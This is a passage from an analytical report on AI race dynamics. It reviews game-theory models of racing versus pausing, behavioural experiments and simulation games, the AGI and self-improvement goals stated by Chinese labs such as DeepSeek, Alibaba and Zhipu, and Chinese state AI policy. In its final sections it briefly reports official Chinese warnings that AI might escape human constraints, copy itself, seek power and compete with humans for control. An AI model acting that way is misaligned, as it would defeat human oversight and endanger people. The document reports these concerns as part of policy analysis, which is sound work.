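A government can also decline to race, so suppose two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning the race is worth 100, coming second is worth −100, and a disaster is worth −D to both. If both pause, each gets 0. If one races alone, the chance of disaster is 15%, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. All these numbers are illustrative.

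A state that races alone expects 0.85 × 100 − 0.15D, and the state that paused expects −0.85 × 100 − 0.15D. If both race, the prospects of winning and losing cancel out, and each expects −0.2D. The results for three values of D are:

| What a state and its rival do | D = 300 | D = 1000 | D = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state races, the rival pauses | 40 | −65 | −215 |
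| The state pauses, the rival races | −130 | −235 | −385 |
| Both race | −60 | −200 | −400 |

When D is 300, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 40 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −60 instead of −130 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −60 each, in another prisoner's dilemma.

When D is 1000, each state prefers to do what the other does. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0 by pausing and −65 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −235 by pausing and −200 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Racing is the better choice only if a state is more than 65% sure that its rival will race.

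When D is 2000, pausing is better even if the rival races, because −385 is better than −400.

The two switches come at D = 567 and D = 1700. They are far apart because racing adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster if the rival has paused, but only 5 if the rival is already racing. The rival's choice affects the decision only between these two values. A government that puts the harm from a disaster, D, below 567 wants to race even if the rival would hold back, so the rival is not its real reason for racing. Above 1700, the government should pause even if the rival builds the technology anyway.

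These calculations treat the rival's choice as fixed. If the rival would always race when the state races but might pause when the state pauses, then even with D at 300, pausing is better for the state if the rival would also pause more than 54% of the time.

### Whether a pause would hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They chose this figure because, in surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

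A state that pauses runs no such risk and can still win. The moratorium in this model is therefore closer to a slow, safe contest than to a lasting ban, which makes it easier for a self-interested state to accept.

The decision depends on C, the cost of losing control, compared with a safe win worth 1. It also depends on the winner's advantage W, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if a safe loss is as good as a win. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let s be the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85. Racing gives a boost B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

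C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If the rival races, a state should pause only when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. These are the same three situations as in the simpler game. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier, and with σ at 0.2 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers them.

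Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. It should then pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those two values, the frontrunner should pause even though the laggard races, because pausing lowers its own risk of causing a disaster and still leaves it more likely than not to win.

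Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a pause, as well as American opinion polls, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and little of the evidence shows what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

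Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
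- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. As long as the follower's share is less than half, leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. For example, let V be 100, I be 10, π be 0.8, D be 1000 and S be 0. The leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so a player will deploy AGI first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a larger D would widen it.

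But someone always deploys in this comparison. If neither player did, each would get 0, which is far better than −130. Tan leaves that possibility out because the race is already under way in the model, and each player takes its opponent's acceleration as given. "Rivals will build it anyway" is therefore an assumption of the model, which can't also be evidence for it. The cancellation also requires a disaster to be equally likely whoever goes first. We can reproduce the cancellation in the two-state game by setting the chance of disaster at 15% whether one state races or both do. Against a rival that races, racing is then better than pausing by 85, no matter how large D is.

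Tan also considers a player who believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Both players may believe this, though at most one can be right. The belief gives a player an additional reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference in safety. With D at 1000, a player who thinks its system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's 80% gains another 50 by leading. Among players who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to race.

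Roussel and colleagues think that two states which fear losing control enough could keep a pause agreement out of self-interest. Tan, by contrast, expects voluntary agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. To remove the suicide region, Tan proposes that the winner share its gains or that anyone who deploys an unsafe AGI pay a penalty. In the example above, the follower's share would have to be about 49%. The penalty would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, a sum Tan admits nobody could pay.

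Part of the disagreement is about timing. Tan models the last decision before deployment, whereas Roussel and colleagues model a policy that a state could adopt earlier. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because a state can safely wait if it knows that its rival isn't ready, but worries about a final sprint when one of them gets close. Tan suggests that the model fits how the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, when experts were warning of disaster. But both countries would also have sped up if their leaders had thought the danger was small.

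In both models, each side chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. Once the leading firm's AI capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

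Fudenberg and Koh again found three cases, which depend on the disaster risk per unit of time. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, in which they advance only as fast as safety does. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing all the time is not. Between the two values, either can last. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

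In one example, the risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If it slows down and its rival later does the same, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. The loss would be different with other numbers, but the example shows that a failed attempt at restraint need not be ruinous.

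To reach this joint pacing, however, the leader has to wait for the follower to catch up. A company might accept that, but it would be much harder for a government that regards its lead as protection against an enemy. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but in their model, a firm that falls behind loses only profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough, so a real agreement would depend heavily on verification.

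### How the size of the lead changes the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrower lead always makes the winner less careful when everyone's capability is public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a narrower lead can also make a race safer. In its model, two states gradually learn about a new military technology, and in every period each can wait or deploy a version of it. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but until a state has fully mastered the technology, a more powerful version is also more likely to cause a disaster. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, the state that is behind can cause a disaster too.

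If the laggard is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits. Catching up gives it a reason to deploy, so the danger rises as the gap closes. But if the laggard is very hostile and close enough to win by taking risks, it will take them. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer has to take those risks. A slowdown that reduces America's lead, or an export control that increases it, could therefore raise or lower the risk.

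The same model shows how safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful versions when they have more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to below 17%, both states use them at every stage, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements lower the total risk again. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so states that coordinate badly would face a higher risk.

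The gap also affects what the two sides can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being ahead is large, the pact prevents a race only for certain sizes of gap.

### How people play

These models assume that players calculate perfectly, unlike real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average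 race lasted nine.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 90%, a player who chose unsafe development in one round out of nine ran a 10% risk, and would beat an opponent who always played safe.

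Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People who avoided risk in a separate gambling task didn't play significantly more safely either. Tan's explanation for why danger fails to deter racers, that both sides suffer the disaster, can't account for these results. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and Tan expects danger to deter in that case.

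The opponent's previous move seemed to matter more. Among participants who had played safe in the previous round and were level with their opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%, which is how reactive racers behave. Participants who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this result was barely significant and disappeared when the analysis left out first-round choices. It also didn't hold for participants who had just played unsafe. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than these results justify.

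Fernández Domingos and Han didn't plan the analysis of copying in advance, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect. Every participant faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A few minutes of online play between strangers also differs greatly from a government's decision.

Role-playing games come closer to real politics, though they are harder to learn from. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, totalling almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually two states and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides what AI research to fund, without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then works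 out the combined results.

Races often made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which Tan's players cannot do, and those agreements often came under strain. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These lessons are the impressions of three senior facilitators, collected in structured interviews. The facilitators didn't count how many agreements survived. The game also begins with something like a race and is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. It is therefore good evidence that people in such a situation think of making agreements, but weak evidence about how often those agreements would work.

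### Many firms, divided governments and mistaken beliefs

Most of these models have two players, but several companies compete at the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

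Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. These results are therefore not forecasts. With a lower risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule. The model still shows why labs might race even when racing is against their joint interest. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but counts only its own share of the extra danger. When Gan adds more labs, each has a stronger incentive to race.

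If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. So in this model, a company that says its competitors would carry on without it is mostly right, unless a law binds them all.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a state as one rational player is a simplification. An American administration has to think about the next election, for example, and may prefer a policy that helps it within four years to one that is better for the country over twenty. Competition among companies can also draw a country into a race its government did not choose.

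Governments may also misjudge the danger. Suppose that in the two-state game, one government puts the loss from a disaster at 300 and the other puts it at 1000. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would pause if its rival did, but because the first races, it races too, even if its own estimate is the correct one. Shared evidence about the risks is therefore valuable, because a pause that both sides would keep may depend on both of them believing that evidence.

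A pause is worth more if safety research continues in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level reduces all later danger by almost two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a counterargument that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make such models safe. If that is right, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. In Gan's model, going slower without learning anything about safety would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

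Most of the models also leave out copying. *Racing to the Precipice* assigns each team a capability, and the trailing players in the other two-player models improve through their own work. But in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower closes a fraction of the gap each month by copying the leader's advances, and it stops gaining this way if it overtakes the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows, so its past speed is a poor guide to how soon it would catch up.

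Finally, most of the models assume that both sides care equally about winning. Suppose that D is 300 and that one state values winning at 100 and coming second at −100, as before, while the other values them at only 20 and −20. The keener state races whatever its rival does. The other would prefer to pause if its rival paused, because racing alone would bring it −28. But with its rival racing, it gets −60 by racing and −62 by pausing. It therefore races too, and to the keener state it would look like a state that would race whatever its rival did.

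## What Chinese companies say they are building

In game theory, each side's goals are given, but a government has to find out what its rival wants. One source of evidence about China is the companies that build its frontier models. The leaders of several have said they want AGI, and some want AI that improves itself. How much these statements reveal depends on what the leaders mean by AGI, what they had to gain by making them, and what their companies have done since.

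### What AGI means in China

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI". In that weaker sense it covers any system that can do many kinds of task, including today's chatbots, but not one that only recognises faces or plays Go. A call for more of it in a Chinese document may therefore just be a call for versatile software.

Company leaders often use the English letters "AGI" instead, as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, does in a talk quoted in Caijing's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026). This rules out the weaker sense, but speakers who use the letters still differ on how capable a system must be to count. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, describes AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" that would free people from 80% of their routine work. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's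 Qwen models, gave a humbler description in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. He said that AGI was really about solving rare problems for which a user can't find help anywhere, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, hopes that AGI will be able to build the next version of itself.

A company that built what Lin describes would have an extremely useful assistant, while one that built what Liang describes could use it to speed up its own research and pull ahead of its rivals.

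Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks a general intelligence must be able to set its own tasks and act on its own values, and that it learns to do so by interacting with a world. In 2024 his institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child in a simulated home. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has argued that AGI will need a physical body. If they are right, restricting large language models would not block every route to AGI, and China's strength in robotics would matter more. Liang expects AI to enter the physical world eventually, but he first wants to build AI that can improve itself, then use it to solve robotics.

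### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, has been unusually consistent about its goal of building AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for the lab until 2026. In 2023 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the new company would work on AGI, starting with language models because they might be a necessary step towards it.

Liang explained the strategy in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Most Chinese developers were then copying the design of Llama, an American open-weight model, and building applications on top of it. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted products quickly. "But our destination is AGI," he said, so DeepSeek had to find new designs that would achieve more with limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing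 power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to their models learning less from the same data. He expected AGI in two, five or ten years.

Liang wanted Chinese companies to contribute to innovation after decades of using other people's, and he said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. He did not say that he wanted to stop the United States from building powerful AI first. ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity, but not competition or safety.

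In May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first round of outside funding, worth 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), of which Liang contributed 40%. A purported transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors began to circulate in July, and The Low Down, a newsletter from the company Momentum Works, published parts of it in English. Liang has not confirmed the text, but its main point, that he would put AGI ahead of short-term revenue, had been reported before the leak. While the round was still open, The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* cited a Bloomberg report that he had told investors this.

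In the transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek's first goal for its models is "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful". A model that helps DeepSeek's researchers lets them finish its successor sooner, and Liang calls this "the fastest route to AGI". This is a form of recursive self-improvement, although he says the AI still works only in tandem with people. To go further, DeepSeek would need to solve continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after its initial training. Liang admits that nobody has found a method that really works. He expects AI to speed up AI research more and more, but without a critical point at which AGI suddenly arrives.

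He says the government "won't give me a single cent." He hopes to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and he thinks DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its existing models if technical progress stopped.

*The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked minutes, describes DeepSeek as largely behaving as if AGI were its goal. The company put so little effort into its consumer products that it once considered closing them. Managers try to keep compulsory tasks to half of working time, and researchers can spend the rest on their own ideas. Researchers rarely work overtime, and Liang doesn't sound to ChinaTalk as if he is racing against time. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

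### Alibaba

Alibaba runs online shops and sells cloud computing. On 24 September 2025 its CEO, Wu, gave a speech called "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) reproduces in English. He said that AGI now seemed inevitable, but that "AI will not stop at AGI" and would move on to a superintelligence that could improve itself.

Wu described three stages. In the first, AI learns general reasoning skills from human writing. In the second, which he said had already begun, it uses tools and writes software to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, it surpasses people. He said this would require raw data from the physical world instead of human summaries. A carmaker's AI, for example, could learn from all the data its vehicles produce instead of from customer surveys. AI would also need to learn by itself, which would include building its own training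 infrastructure and upgrading its own design.

afraw (2025) writes in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* that this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Until then, Chinese technologists had talked constantly about AGI without believing in it much, which afraw calls a "faith gap".

Much of the rest of the speech was a sales pitch. Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems, that only five or six cloud platforms in the world might meet the demand, and that each person might one day rely on 100 advanced chips. Alibaba hopes to be one of those platforms. Wu said it was investing 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow. That is a serious commitment, but data centres can earn money from ordinary business customers even if superintelligence never arrives, so we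 can't tell from the spending whether Alibaba believes in Wu's third stage or only in the second.

### Zhipu, Tencent and others

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and the Chinese state is one of its main customers. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. In a letter released that day, its founder, Tang Jie, wrote that the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models within the year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). But two days later, at AGI-Next, he said that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening", because American companies mostly keep their large models closed and the success of Chinese open models was misleading.

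In July Tang told employees that Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). One of the four technical priorities in his Touch High plan was "fully self-training". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that by November he was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Tang said more about the dangers than Liang or Wu did. He warned that self-improving AI would create new risks for human oversight, and his July plan included "extreme safety governance" and research into how models reach their decisions.

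Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in December 2025. He described his aims in a conversation with a Tencent executive on 5 June 2026, which appears in English in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). He said the most important thing was to establish "a long-term, AGI-based organization in China". He wanted it to balance basic model development, products and frontier research, and thought China was doing too little frontier research. He compared the state of AI to that of the personal computer in the 1970s, and contrasted this with the anxiety in Silicon Valley that AI would take everyone's job within two years.

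At AGI-Next in January, Yao said that AI was already gradually improving itself, since Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change, not a sudden leap. In June, he did not name self-improving AI as a goal.

Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, told the AGI-Next audience that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, quoting an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Policymakers and investors packed the room, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). In September, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers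 map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The paper describes a path to AI that improves without human help.

Chow presents this interest as an attempt to catch up with American labs, which had made self-improvement a priority. The timing does not clearly support this, since Wu described self-improving AI more than eight months before Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was getting closer to it. But Wu may well have picked up the idea from American labs earlier, because it dates from the 1960s and Chinese founders follow Silicon Valley closely.

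### Comparing the words with the money

Any company can say that it wants AGI, so a better test is whether the company gives up something to pursue it, such as revenue, computing power or the time of its best people.

DeepSeek does well by this test because it neglected a popular chatbot and spent years without outside investors. Tencent's record is more mixed. It dissolved its AI Lab and moved the core researchers to the department that builds large language models, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*. But Yao assigned his strongest post-training specialists to improve Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, because he thought it critical to keep its daily users. Many of his engineers didn't understand the decision. He has also said that a fairly small model that rivals large ones on most tasks could be very valuable in China. One Tencent researcher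 told 36Kr that Yao was more eager to move fast than senior management, so they may not share his ambition.

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. One investor at the DeepSeek meeting said global leaders in AI might each be investing on the scale of $100 billion. Amazon told its shareholders in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, though this included warehouses as well as data centres. Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $17 billion a year. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, in 2026. Lin thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China.

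American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending is weak evidence that they lack interest in AGI. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024, and he blamed the bans on advanced chips. A shortage can also change how a company divides its chips between customers and research. Lin said that serving customers took up the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, whereas American labs put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models. Suppose that two labs want AGI equally and give research whatever compute their customers don't use. If the first has 100 units and its customers need 80, research gets 20%, while if the second has 1,000 units and its customers need 400, research gets 60%. The first lab would look far more commercial.

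Chips are only part of the explanation. Yao said American customers were more willing to pay for AI, which gives American labs more revenue to invest. He also thought Chinese researchers preferred problems someone had already shown to be solvable, and Lin said wealthy people in China preferred safe investments. Liang told his investors that China was behind in high-quality training data mainly because the Americans had started earlier. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that more money or chips would not speed up this work. He also complained that far too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, which spread their resources thin. If export controls ended now, Chinese spending would probably rise, but it might not reach American levels.

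### What the speakers had to gain

Most of these statements helped the speaker sell or recruit. Wu was addressing potential cloud customers. Tang wrote his January letter on the day his company's shares began trading. Liang had no plans to raise money when he gave his 2024 interview, but he needed researchers. When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could attract them without publicity, he replied that the best people are drawn to the hardest problems. A company that says it is building AGI appeals more to such people than one with an easier goal.

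Liang had other reasons to invest 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek, such as keeping control of it and making a profit, but his investment is still much better evidence that the company is serious about AGI than his words are. Some made-up percentages show why. Suppose a company is as likely as not to be serious about AGI. If 90% of serious companies would say in a pitch that they want AGI, and so would 60% of the others, hearing it raises the probability that the company is serious from 50% to only 60%. If 30% of serious founders would put billions of yuan of their own money into the work, but only 3% of the others would, seeing a founder do so raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

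Chinese executives also have political reasons to choose their words carefully. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's regulators, who then stopped the share offering of Ant, its financial affiliate. Regulators went on to punish other technology companies, and many founders retreated into cautious jargon or silence, according to afraw. The mood changed after DeepSeek's success made AI a matter of national pride. Some people who now talk about AGI may have wanted it for years and only recently felt free to say so, while others may be following a fashion. A company may also be working on AGI but avoid mentioning it out of caution.

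### Whether the intent would last

These statements matter to the argument that rivals will build powerful AI anyway mainly as evidence of the companies' motives. That evidence is strong for DeepSeek and fairly good for Zhipu, which told its staff to put research ahead of sales. It is weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, whose conduct would also make sense if they only wanted to sell useful products.

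None of these leaders said what they would do if American labs slowed down. Liang resembles a committed racer in that his reasons for wanting AGI don't depend on fear of the United States, so an American slowdown would not remove them. He might progress more slowly, though, with fewer American successes to copy. Yao said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but that few of them will explore an unproven one.

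A slowdown might also make Chinese companies more ambitious. In January Lin gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. If American labs stopped advancing, the odds would look better, and investors who had thought the race lost might put in more money. Tang's warnings about human oversight suggest he might welcome limits that applied to everyone, though the heads of American labs have given similar warnings and kept building.

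An order from Beijing would be much harder to ignore. During their 2021 crackdown on the technology industry, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion and quickly destroyed much of the private tutoring business. The Information reported that the government's 2026 investigation into the sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, left other founders "jittery". ChinaTalk warns against taking literally Liang's claim that the government won't give him a cent, because the Communist Party has so much power over a small lab. If the Party decided that AGI was too dangerous, DeepSeek could hardly keep working on it openly. The Party could also press a more cautious company, such as Tencent, to move faster.

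## What the Chinese state is aiming at

Whether the Communist Party would stop a lab from building AGI or push it to go faster depends on what China's leaders want from AI. The government has adopted three major AI plans since 2017, none of which commits it to building AGI before the United States does. The most recent plan mentions AGI, but specialists disagree about how significant that is.

### What the plans contain

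In its New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the State Council called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their work. Americans were right to see this as an ambition to lead. But the plan has no target for a machine that can do most intellectual work, and a country could meet the targets it does have with excellent factory robots and surveillance cameras.

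The AI+ initiative of August 2025 is about putting AI to use. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to reach over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. As Transformer points out, the document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 for the years 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and a few other technologies, the planners add that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the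 blog post that gives this translation, puts the mention at less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The weaker sense fits a little awkwardly here, since general-purpose chatbots already exist and nobody needs to explore how to develop them. So the planners may well have meant AGI, but they set no date or budget for it. The Politburo had already called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023.

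The planners were more specific about what AI developers need. They want better AI chips, software to support them, and research on new model architectures and core algorithms, according to AI News' *China’s five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). Yet Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

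Officials have since explained how they mean to carry out the plan. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, promised support for advanced training chips, brain-inspired AI and world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. But he put applications first, according to Zhao and Zhou's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (赵 and 周, 2026). Over 30% of China's larger manufacturers already used AI, and the ministry wanted to bring it into many more production lines. In November the planning agency likewise said practical use should drive technical innovation, according to CCTV's (央视网) *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026).

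### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an unusually dark passage about AI on 16 November 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and might even threaten human survival.

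Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says others may take it as the journal's own opinion. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress.

A 2024 AI safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator had already raised this fear, saying that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that AI should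 "always remain under human control". Qing Yuan quotes other parts of the same speech at length and repeats this demand.

The essay therefore repeated an existing worry in a more important publication. Eleven days later the journal's website ran the passage again, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the wording was probably not an accident. But the journal repeating itself does not show that the Politburo shares the view. Not all senior officials write this way, either. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers in September that listed a threat to the security of the political regime among six main risks, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen worried most about deepfakes and foreign influence operations and did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks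 Different From China*.

Even if the essay does express official policy, that policy would not be to slow down. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits and better ways to detect risks, but also room for companies to experiment. An official who fully agreed with the essay could still approve a larger DeepSeek training run, as long as the lab could show that people remained in charge. Qing Yuan also recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and blames unilateral export controls for much of the mistrust between the great powers.

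### AI as something to spread through the economy

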